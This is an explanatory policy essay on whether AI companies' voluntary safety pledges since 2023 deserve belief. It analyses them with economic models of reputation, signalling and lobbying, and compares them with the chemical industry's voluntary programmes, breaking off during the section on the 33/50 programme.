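# How Credible Are the Voluntary Promises of AI Companies?

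## What AI companies have promised since 2023

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise to do something that no law or contract requires. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, help people recognise AI-made pictures and publish their own safety rules. The best-known set of promises dates from July 2023, when the White House persuaded seven companies to agree to eight. Others followed in Munich, Seoul and Washington. A set of principles came out in London in December 2026, but it is unclear whether these count as a promise.

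Pledges are easy to confuse with self-regulation and safety frameworks. Under self-regulation, an industry writes, applies and polices its own rules. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it five days after the White House announcement, according to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. A safety framework is a single developer's published policy on which model dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

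A company's policy paper recommends what governments or society should do, usually without committing the company to anything. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic both published such statements on how to regulate AI in late 2026, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A spending commitment promises a stated amount of money or computing power for a stated purpose. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year effort to control AI systems smarter than people.

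A promise's credibility is how far it deserves belief, given the incentives and record of whoever makes it. Trust is how far people in fact believe the promise or the company. People may disbelieve a firm that has kept its word for years, or believe a likeable chief executive's promise that nothing compels the company to keep. Opinion surveys measure trust and are nearly useless for judging credibility.

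| Date | Promise | Who promised, and to whom | By when | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Seven AI companies, later 16, to the US government and the public | No date; in effect until regulation covers the same ground | The text names nobody | The text names no penalty |
| February 2024 | Munich accord on elections and AI | 20 technology companies, later 27, to the public | Steps run "through 2024" | The text names nobody | The text names no penalty |
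| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20, to the UK and South Korean governments | Safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France | Each company, with outsiders if it chooses | The text names no penalty |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (the 2026 accord) | Six companies, to the US government | First items by 31 December 2026, others by 31 January 2027 | Outside evaluators and review committees that the companies have to set up | Unknown |
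| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | No confirmed signatories; six large companies and others helped with the text | No date | Nobody | Nothing |

### The White House commitments

President Biden's administration announced the first set on 21 July 2023. The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. The full text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, runs to about three pages. In plain words, the companies said they would:

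1. Attack their own models to find out what can go wrong (the trade calls this red-teaming), with outside experts as well as staff, and look at weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying and bias.
2. Share what they learn about dangers, and about tricks for getting round safeguards, with one another and with governments.
3. Guard the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal staff. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model.
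4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Build watermarks or similar markers so that people can recognise AI-made sound and pictures.
6. Publish a report with each major new model on what it can do, where it fails and how it did in safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer, and help students and workers to benefit from it.

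The companies "intend" these commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This is only a statement of intent, and it doesn't specify who decides whether a law covers enough of the same issues. A company could plausibly declare itself free of the commitments after a fairly weak law takes effect.

The commitments cover fewer models than most summaries suggest. The July text, as Ee and O'Brien quote it, covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Under that wording, a company slightly behind the leader could keep releasing models without any obligations. The text in the White House archive instead sets the threshold at the most advanced model the company itself has produced. This includes companies behind the frontier, but still seems to exclude a cheaper or smaller model released after a company's flagship.

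Ee and O'Brien also list what the companies left out. The promise to mark AI content covers sound and pictures but apparently not text. The commitments set no rule for when a company may let the public download a model's weights, a point on which Meta disagreed with most of the others. The largest gap seems to be that the commitments do not specify how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test.

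### Munich and Seoul

On 16 February 2024, with more than forty countries due to vote that year, technology companies announced a narrower promise at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that fake what candidates or election officials say and do, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. Baker McKenzie's *Global*, a law-firm bulletin, lists twenty signatories at the launch, including model developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and platforms such as Meta, Snap, TikTok and X. The conference later counted 27, after Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and ZEFR joined.

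The accord has seven goals and eight steps. Under the steps, signatories are "seeking to detect" deceptive content on their platforms, "seeking to appropriately address" what they detect, and "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels "as appropriate". A company that tries and fails has therefore kept its word, and one that tries half-heartedly has more or less kept it too. The accord does not cover research demonstrations or models mainly for business customers. Its most definite term is the time limit, as the steps run only through 2024.

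Three months later, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea got sixteen companies to agree to a more demanding set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The rest were Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, China's Zhipu.ai, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government added more organisations to the list in February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at twenty, including the chipmaker Nvidia.

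The Seoul text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), draws heavily on the White House promises, repeating all eight almost item by item in one long sentence. It adds a requirement that each company publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. In the framework, the company sets thresholds for the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable and explains how it will keep its models below them. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot do so.

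That is the strongest sentence in any of the texts from 2023 and 2024, but each company sets its own thresholds. Under the commitments, companies should do so with input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each company should also explain how outsiders take part in judging its risks, "if at all". Companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons. A Seoul signatory could therefore raise a threshold that its next model was about to cross, explain why in public, and still comply with the letter of the commitments.

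### The two sets of late 2026

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026. President Trump's AI task force has since agreed with them on deadlines for four of the commitment's items. LaCasse reports that nobody yet knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

The Dumfries House Principles appeared on 4 December. In September, King Charles III had met AI leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks with participants. According to the foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House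 Principles on AI* (2026), people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed, along with figures from government, universities, charities and philanthropy.

*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (The New Statesman (Ghana), 2026) gives the wording of the ten principles. The first describes AI as "an essential engine of human progress", and the second describes prudence at the frontier as "common sense". The next three state that AI must serve people and the environment, that power over it "carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable", and that humans must stay accountable "where stakes are ultimate". The sixth extends the others to the physical world. The seventh calls for AI that is "safe, honest, and transparent by design", and the eighth calls for benefits and burdens to be shared fairly. The last two concern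 fulfilling work, and education for young and disadvantaged people.

These headings include more specific "practical implications", some of which Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) relays from Politico. People should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the gravest decisions about health, justice, education or security, and children need particular protection from manipulation. Developers should also address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", as quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

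Accounts conflict over whether any companies signed the Dumfries House principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the principles have no list of signatories. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* cites an AI Weekly report that no firm formally signed and that royal sources spoke only of "voluntary support". It seems more likely that no firm signed, because the foundation's own announcement names participants but no signatories. The announcement quotes George Osborne of OpenAI saying "we welcome" the principles, which is a much weaker commitment than promising to follow them.

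The ten sentences of the Dumfries text also never have a company as their subject. Their subjects are AI, prudence, power, accountability, benefits and the principles themselves. By the definition at the start, the text is probably a statement of shared values and not a commitment, although journalists and campaigners can still quote it against the companies that helped to write it.

### Why governments ask for pledges

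Voluntary pledges have come faster than legislation. Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of the leading AI labs in May 2023, and the White House had its eight promises by late July. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. LaCasse reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates was still asking Congress for AI legislation in December 2026.

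Voluntary promises are also flexible, which helps when nobody is sure what a good rule would be. The 2023 text calls testing models for dangers "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a legislature that had written a test into law that summer might well have chosen a poor one. Promises can also apply across borders, whereas no single parliament could have bound the American, Chinese and Emirati companies that agreed to the Seoul commitments. But a company can weaken a flexible promise as easily as it can strengthen it.

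A pledge can also serve as a trial for regulation. The White House presented its list of pledges as a way to "advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and part of it soon became mandatory. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of their red-teaming to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, less than fifteen months later.

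Whether pledges usually lead to law is much less clear. Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether the White House commitments would be a "building block" for regulation or a "blocker". The second possibility is called forestalling regulation, in which a company promises voluntary action to make a binding law less likely. Officials who have just announced a pledge also have some reason to defend it as sufficient. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments. According to *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

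The same disagreement arose over the Dumfries text. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Hassabis, who valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also welcomed the principles, but Thesis9 reports that he warned companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

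### Four things to check in a pledge

The first thing to look for in a promise is precision, meaning that two fair-minded people would agree on whether the company had kept it. The other criteria depend on this one. The second is verifiability, meaning that someone outside the company can find out whether it kept the promise. The third is how much the company must give up to keep its word, in money, time, sales or secrecy. A promise to do what the company would have done anyway requires no sacrifice and changes nothing. The fourth is the penalty, meaning what the company loses if it breaks the promise.

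In the sixth White House commitment, companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope." The reports should cover safety evaluations and serious limitations, among other things. The promise is fairly precise, but it doesn't define "significant", and it lets companies withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that they think it irresponsible to disclose. Because the releases and reports are both public, anyone can notice when a model arrives without a report. It is far harder to notice that a company has left out a bad result. Reporting places a modest burden on companies, since it takes staff time and may reveal unwelcome facts about a product on sale. OpenAI had already published a report of this kind with GPT-4 in March 2023, so for OpenAI the promise mostly continued an existing practice. The text sets no penalty for breaking the promise,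 so the only sanction is bad publicity.

The seventh promise, by contrast, is vague. It reads "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research", and goes on to cover privacy, the protection of children and the management of risk. "Empowering" could mean a bigger budget, a seat in meetings or the right to stop a release, and "generally" weakens the promise further. Outsiders see little of how a company treats its safety staff, and the company decides how much to spend. This promise also carries no formal penalty, and bad publicity is a weaker threat because a critic would first have to show that the company had broken it. A company could halve its safety team soon after signing and still claim to have kept the promise, by arguing that the remaining staff had more influence than before.

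## When a promise without a penalty deserves belief

The White House, Munich and Seoul texts contain no penalty, so a company needs some other reason to keep those promises. It may fear for its reputation, care about the promise's aim, or hope to avoid a stricter law. Economists and political scientists have modelled all of these motives, mostly for other industries or for governments. A company's lobbying is evidence of which motive it has. The worked examples use invented figures, so only their reasoning applies to real companies.

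### Reputation, secrecy and rivals

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a firm would keep a promise that no court will enforce. The firm in their model sells goods whose quality buyers cannot check before paying, and its managers care only about money. If it delivers lower quality than it promised, every customer hears about it and stops buying. The firm therefore keeps its promise only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. In a perfectly competitive market, where the price just covers the cost, the firm has no future profits to lose and always cheats. Buyers have to pay a premium above that price to give the firm a reason to keep its promise.

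The same reasoning applies to a safety pledge. A company that cares only about money will keep one when:

cost of keeping the pledge ≤ chance of detection × (penalty + value of future trust)

Suppose a company has promised to test each new model for a month before release, and the delay will cost it $40 million. The penalty for skipping the test is zero. Trust brings in an extra $5 million a year, and at 5% interest an endless stream of that size is worth $100 million today. If outsiders were certain to notice a skipped test, the company would keep its word. If it can hide its testing well enough that the chance of detection is only 20%, it expects to lose just $20 million by cheating, and it skips the test. The break-even chance is 40%. (All these numbers are invented.)

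Klein and Leffler assume that everyone learns of cheating at once, which is too optimistic for AI because outsiders rarely see careless testing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes self-reporting without outside verification as the only accountability mechanism behind the AI labs' voluntary commitments. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that some technical methods of proving how a company runs its models mean little without a trusted third party to verify the result. Klein and Leffler also point out that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry suffers. This weakens joint pledges, because if the public remembers only that "AI companies" broke a promise, the company that broke it bears a fraction of the damage.

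Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, modelled what a company does when outsiders see only part of its work. In the model, an AI vendor decides how open its product is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. Its customer decides how closely to watch the product, and a regulator can punish only what somebody can prove. The vendor does no more than meet the visible requirement, because more openness would cost money and make punishment more likely.

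In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. When switching vendors is expensive for customers and there are no independent audits, the vendor lowers the chance to 37%. Making switching easier lowers it to 27%, and adding independent audits lowers it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose the model's settings for illustration, so the ranking of these results matters more than their sizes. The equations also make the vendor's effort proportional to the penalty, so a vendor facing no penalty does nothing. That is probably too pessimistic for a company with a valuable reputation, because the model leaves reputation out.

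A race with rivals can break the reputation condition even when nothing is secret. If a competitor is a few weeks behind, the cost of a month's delay might rise from $40 million to $150 million, more than all the company's future trust is worth. A race can also shrink the value of trust. If managers expect the race to end in three years, and think the winner will not need anyone's goodwill after that, trust that brings in $5 million a year is worth only about $14 million today. They would then skip the $40 million test even if they were certain to be found out.

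Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled such a race between two teams. A careful team takes safety precautions, which cost money and time. A careless team skips them and moves faster, 1.5 times as fast in the paper's main example, but a disaster may wipe out its winnings. With a disaster risk of 50% and the paper's other settings, their formulas give these average payoffs per round, in arbitrary units:

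| | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 51 | 0.6 |
| Careless team | 76 | 38.5 |

A team earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does, but two careful teams earn 51 each, while two careless teams earn only 38.5 each. At this speed, the model predicts that carelessness will spread and leave everyone worse off whenever the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%.

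Han and colleagues propose a conditional pledge as a remedy. Each team promises to be careful, and the agreement takes effect only if both teams promise. A team that refuses may race as it likes, but a punishment slows down any team that pledges and then cheats. In their simulations of a short race, this arrangement gave good results at every level of risk they considered. The punishment is essential because some teams in the model pledge only to exploit careful rivals. AI companies have so far adopted the voluntary part of the scheme but not the punishment.

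Companies account for their rivals in their safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep certain protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever happens, but it says only that it will "strive to advance" the industry-wide steps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* also addresses what happens if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

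Conditions like these make a promise easier to believe, because the company is no longer promising to fall behind its rivals, but they also make the promise less valuable. In the model, a team's promise depends on whether its rival has pledged, which anyone can check. A clause about a rival's safeguards depends on a judgement, and if the company makes that judgement itself, it has an obvious interest in the answer. One careless developer could also release all the others from their promises.

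### Cheap talk and costly signals

People often have to judge a company before it has much of a record, and they can start with what it says. Cheap talk, a statement the speaker can make without any direct loss whether it is true or false, can still carry information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed sender whose message influences what a receiver does. They showed that the sender will in effect reveal only a range within which the truth lies, and that talk is more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

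Suppose a new model's danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and only the company knows the value. The regulator wants to respond to the true danger, while the company wants a response that fits a danger 10 points lower. The company can't credibly report an exact number, because the regulator would expect it to understate the danger. The most it can credibly report is whether the danger is above or below 70.

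When the regulator hears "low", it assumes a danger of 35, the middle of the range from 0 to 70, and when it hears "high", it assumes 85. A company whose model's danger is exactly 70 would like the regulator to assume 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85, so it gains nothing by lying. Below 70 it prefers to say "low", and above 70 it prefers "high". But if the company wanted a response 25 or more points below the truth, no dividing line would keep it honest, and the regulator should ignore whatever it said.

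How much to believe a company therefore depends on the subject. An AI company and the public both want to stop thieves from stealing model weights, so the company's assurances about security are worth something. The interests of the company and the public are much further apart on whether to delay a profitable release.

Where interests conflict, actions are better evidence than words, provided that they are too burdensome to be worth faking but still worthwhile for the honest. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed this with employers who can see an applicant's education but not the applicant's ability. In his example, weaker workers are worth 1 to an employer and stronger workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs weaker workers 1 and stronger workers one half, in money and effort. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else.

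The education therefore earns a worker 1 in extra pay. A required level above 1 costs weaker workers more than that, so they skip it, while a level below 2 costs stronger workers less, so they get it. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if the workers learn nothing useful. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

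A signal separates sincere firms from insincere ones when it costs a sincere firm less than being believed is worth, and costs an insincere firm more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being believed is worth $50 million to either kind of firm. Letting outside auditors examine every model before release costs a sincere firm $20 million, because it already tests carefully and the auditors find little. It costs an insincere firm $80 million in late launches and embarrassing findings, so only the sincere firm invites the auditors. An expensive gesture can also be uninformative. A $20 million gift to a safety charity costs both firms the same, and both would pay it to gain $50 million. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for the related question of how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for.

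*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI and describes four kinds of costly signal. The political scientist Kai Quek had derived the same four in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) by asking whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the final cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The definitions in the table come from Quek, and the examples come from CSET.

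| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens next | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever happens next | Keeping accounts of how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the cost by following through | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

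A pledge like the White House commitments is an attempt to tie the company's hands. The company gives up almost nothing when it announces the pledge. What it loses later by breaking the pledge depends on whether anyone notices and cares, so the reputation condition applies here too. A public promise to do something that no outsider can observe is cheap talk. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about such losses differently from governments, which makes their signals harder to read.

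Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. Sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands made people more inclined to believe a signal only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. Quek's subject is foreign policy, and the experiments measure trust, so they don't establish which signals deserve it. Still, they suggest that a company gains little trust from a small sacrifice that it cannot recover.

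Even a large sacrifice can be hard to interpret. In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, which it described internally as its most capable model yet, but declined to release the model to the public because of its hacking abilities. According to University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. Holding back its best product probably cost Anthropic far more than signing a pledge would have, so the decision is decent evidence of sincerity, and much better evidence than a statement of values. But a company that cared only about profit might have done the same to avoid blame for a wave of break-ins, and limited access can also bring in money and publicity.

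Costly signals can also stop working over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) considered how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle they describe is a "power shift", in which an aggressive country sends the costly signal now, waits, and breaks its word later because it expects to gain enough by doing so. In the auditing example, the insincere firm would pay for $80 million of audits if being believed were worth $200 million. Another obstacle is a "type shift", in which the sender's aims change after it has sent an honest signal. Patell and Guest are writing about governments, but a company can replace its chief executive, take on new investors or simply reconsider at least as quickly.

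### Promising just enough to avoid a law

An insincere company may still do something useful if it fears a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how this happens with polluting firms. The firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily, and citizens then decide whether to spend money and effort campaigning for a law. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Citizens will campaign only if a law would add enough to what the firms already do, so firms that look ahead clean up just enough to make a campaign not worthwhile. The paper also reports that firms cut toxic releases as the threat of regulation grew.

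Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law on AI testing would be worth $100 million to the public, and that a campaign for it would cost $30 million and have a 50% chance of success. If the companies do nothing, the public campaigns, because its expected gain is $50 million minus $30 million, or $20 million. If the companies voluntarily begin testing worth $40 million to the public, the law would add only another $60 million. A 50% chance of that is worth $30 million, exactly what the campaign costs, so the public doesn't campaign. If the companies offered less than $40 million worth of testing, the campaign would go ahead, and they don't need to offer more than that to prevent it.

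The public still gains in this case, because it gets $40 million worth of safety without a fight, when it could expect only $20 million from fighting. The companies also gain if the voluntary testing costs them less than the risk of the law and the expense of opposing it. If the law were certain to pass, the companies would have to offer $70 million worth of safety, the amount the public would gain from the law after paying for the campaign. The public would then be no better off with the pledge than with the law, and the companies would keep all the savings.

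Lobbying reduces how much companies have to offer. If they spend enough to cut the law's chance of passing from 50% to 35%, voluntary testing worth about $14 million is enough to stop the campaign. At 30%, they don't need to offer anything. An industry that makes laws harder to pass can therefore promise less, even if it never breaks a promise.

Maxwell and colleagues treat voluntary action as an investment that firms make before citizens decide whether to campaign. That describes a chimney filter, which stays in place after the threat of a campaign has passed, better than a pledge to test future AI models, which a company can later break. If the public decides not to campaign because it expects testing worth $40 million, and gets only $10 million, it is worse off than if it had campaigned. The companies have a reason to keep testing only if people would find out that they had stopped and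 could still organise a new campaign.

Sometimes there may be no serious threat of a law. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. The agreements are then a weak substitute, and firms have little reason to offer much. Something like this may have happened in June 2026, when a US executive order asked AI companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before release. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. Companies are likely to promise more while a strict bill has a real chance of passing than after it has failed.

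### Lobbying as evidence of sincerity

If a company promises to test its models and then lobbies against a law that would require the same tests, critics will call it a hypocrite. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, how much the lobbying should count depends on how much more often insincere firms would lobby than sincere ones.

Suppose half of 200 firms are sincere, meaning that they would want to do what they promised even if nobody were watching. If 95% of the sincere firms and 80% of the insincere ones sign a pledge, there are 175 signatories, of which 95 are sincere. Signing raises the chance that a firm is sincere only from 50% to 54%, because nearly every firm would sign.

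Now suppose that 30% of the sincere signatories and 70% of the insincere ones would lobby against a law with the same content. About 28 sincere firms and 56 insincere ones would then lobby, so a signatory that lobbies has only a 34% chance of being sincere. The lobbying should change an observer's estimate much more than the pledge did. These percentages are invented, like the starting point, and different numbers would give a different answer.

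There are good reasons to expect a gap between sincere and insincere firms. The law would cost a sincere firm little beyond what it already plans to spend, and it would bind the firm's rivals too, so the firm would not have to fear losing a race to them. An insincere firm would have to spend money it could otherwise save. Some sincere firms would still object, because a bill might lock in a poor test or add paperwork that makes nobody safer. Han and colleagues also found that punishing every risk-taker can do harm when the danger is low. But their model probably understates the case for binding rules, because in it a disaster wipes out only the careless developer's winnings and hurts nobody outside the race.

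It therefore helps to know what the firm objects to. The next table splits the same invented percentages by how signatories respond to the bill. The percentages for the two kinds of opposition add up to the 30% and 70% above.

| What the signatory does | Share of sincere firms | Share of insincere firms | Chance that such a firm is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbies against the bill's aim | 10% | 45% | 21% |
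| Lobbies against its design but supports its aim | 20% | 25% | 49% |
| Stays out of the debate | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| Spends money in favour of the bill | 30% | 10% | 78% |

An objection to the bill's design lowers the estimate only from 54% to 49%, while an attack on its aim lowers it to 21%. But insincere firms can learn to present every objection as one about design, and if they do, design objections should lower the estimate by more. It is harder for them to imitate a firm that proposes alternative wording and then supports the bill once legislators adopt it. A firm's silence is also weaker evidence than the table indicates if a trade association may be lobbying on its behalf.

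Spending in favour of binding rules raises the estimate the most, but it isn't proof. Innes and Sam (2008) review why firms volunteer to cut pollution, and one reason they list is the hope of bringing about tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. A rich AI company could support compulsory audits because a start-up cannot afford them. If 25% of insincere firms, rather than 10%, would back the bill for that reason, the estimate rises only to 59%.

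Sincerity is also only part of credibility, because a sincere firm may break its promise under pressure from rivals and an insincere one may keep it for fear of the consequences. Suppose sincere firms keep a certain pledge 80% of the time and insincere firms 30% of the time. A signatory then has a 57% chance of keeping the pledge, which falls to 47% if it lobbies against the matching law. If outside audits and a fine led insincere firms to keep the pledge 75% of the time, the same lobbying would lower the chance only from 78% to 77%.

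## What voluntary programmes in other industries achieved

Nobody can yet measure how much AI pledges change what companies do. That would require a group of similar companies that made no pledge, and nearly every leading American developer has signed one. It would also require a record of behaviour that doesn't depend on companies choosing to disclose it. The US chemical industry has both. Many chemical firms stayed out of its voluntary programme, and since 1987 factories have had to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes them as the Toxics Release Inventory.

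### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association adopted a programme named Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Nash, writing for the US National Academies, found that such codes arise in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider unsafe.

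The codes listed more than a hundred management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a firm could in principle have met it by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm graded its own progress, and the association never expelled any of them for falling short.

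King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* followed 3,606 facilities at about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It predicted each plant's toxic emissions from its size and line of business, then compared the prediction with actual emissions. The firms that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, were dirtier than their peers from the start. After 1989, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2.

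The main weakness of the comparison is that firms chose whether to join. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look worse. In one test that compared each firm with its own earlier record, the members' lag was no longer statistically significant, so King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. An analysis that used data up to 2001 and corrected for the kind of firm that joins found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable non-members' plants. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, so the programme would have looked successful without a comparison group.

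Its record on accidents seems better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) compared 2,963 plants inside and outside the programme between 1988 and 2001. The main estimate is that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The larger estimate relies on the assumption that pressure from pollution regulators pushed firms into the programme but had no other effect on accidents. That's questionable, because a plant that expects inspectors may be more careful about everything.

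Members may have taken the safety codes more seriously because accidents are expensive for the firm that has them. In Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a typical accident with injuries took about 1.4% off the firm's share price, and a death took off another 2.6%. Slow progress on emissions probably has no such immediate financial cost.

Barnett and King mainly studied how an accident at one firm affected others. Before Bhopal, the average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The drop was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and almost zero afterwards. Memories of Bhopal were fading anyway, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the programme made the difference. But the damage to other firms also shrank specifically when the company at fault belonged to the programme. Responsible Care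 seems to have done more for the industry's reputation than for its emissions. An AI pledge could likewise calm investors and legislators while the models stay as risky as before.

### What outside certification changed

From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify every member. King had reason to expect an improvement, since he lists impartial checks among the features shared by effective programmes, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

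*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in members' emissions with the change at non-members, and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Neither study rules out a small benefit, and some members may have prepared for the audits before 2005, which would hide part of any benefit.

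A likelier explanation is that the auditors certified only that a firm had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, which it could have without emitting any less. An audit that confirms only that an AI developer followed its own safety framework would have much the same weakness. The 2025 edition of the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017. But without figures for similar plants outside the programme, we can't tell whether the audits contributed to that decline.

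### The dispute over 33/50

In 1991 the EPA launched a programme that asked companies to cut their combined releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 agreed. Members got certificates and favourable publicity. They faced no penalty for dropping out and did not have to accept individual numerical targets. The EPA announced that releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule.

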